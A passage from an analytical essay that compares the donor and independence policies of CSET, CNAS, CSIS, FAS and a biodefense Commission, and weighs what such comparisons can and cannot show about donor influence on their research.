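CSET staff say they choose subjects based on policymakers' questions and their own sense of where analysis is missing. They do not lobby, and they accept money only from donors who respect their independence. Employees must report outside interests that overlap with their work. Managers keep these reports in an internal register, review it twice a year, and can require a disclosure in a publication or take someone off a project. This is a sensible system, but outsiders cannot see the register. The system covers employees' interests, so it does not address the concern that one donor, Open Philanthropy, has supported the whole center.

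CNAS has the most specific policy on gifts. It sends each donor a letter stating that it accepts the money only if it keeps full control of anything the money pays for. It generally refuses anonymous gifts, though it makes exceptions for individuals. It takes no institutional positions and leaves authors responsible for their own conclusions. On the page that describes these policies, CNAS also tells prospective corporate partners that they can "shape strategic policy conversations." Most think tanks offer donors something similar. This gives donors access that someone without the money would find harder to get, though taking part in a conversation is not the same as editing a report.

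CSIS commits in *Financial Information* to naming the donors behind particular projects on publication and event pages. FAS does this well in its biology report, which names its funder, the Future of Life Institute, at the front and says the views are the authors' own. The Commission's update doesn't include even a line on who paid for it, although it recommends investments in diagnostics and countermeasures, and companies in both businesses have supported the Commission.

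Independence policies have failed to settle doubts before. Responsible Statecraft, a magazine critical of American military spending, argues that foreign governments' gifts to Washington think tanks have sometimes come "with strings attached," citing a 2016 payment to CNAS. Governments can also pressure a think tank by withdrawing support. According to InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security*, the Pentagon, whose offices were among CNAS's donors, announced in 2026 that it would limit its ties with several Washington institutes, including CNAS, and keep service members out of certain fellowships there. Neither episode concerned biology. A written promise of editorial control would have protected CNAS from only the first kind of pressure.

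### What the comparison cannot settle

Open Philanthropy has funded five of the organizations and the Future of Life Institute has funded the other, so all six have had a donor worried about AI. If all six had given the subject too much weight, comparing them with one another would not reveal it. A fairer comparison would include similar organizations that received no such money and chose to write about something else, but there is no obvious way to decide which ones those are.

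Donors also choose whom to fund. Open Philanthropy's staff supported Matheny because they already agreed with many of his views, and vaccine makers had good reason to favor a panel already calling for stronger biodefense. A donor and an organization can therefore agree without either having changed its mind. The money then makes one side of a debate more prominent, even if every report is honest.

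The published figures are too coarse for a stricter test. A gift in CNAS's top range could be $500,000 or several million. CSET and the Commission don't say which years they received gifts, so nobody can match a company's gift to the reports that followed. The reports also differ in date, subject and author, and six organizations are too few to separate the effects of those differences from the effect of money. Drafts and records of rejected topics and job candidates would be better evidence than finished publications, but none of them are public.

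Studying an organization before and after its funding changed would reveal more about donor influence than another comparison between organizations. CSET's large grants covered the years up to 2025, and its donor list does not show who is paying for the work its staff published in 2026. If CSET's views on AI or its choice of subjects shifted soon after its main donor changed, that would be better evidence of influence than anything in the current donor lists.
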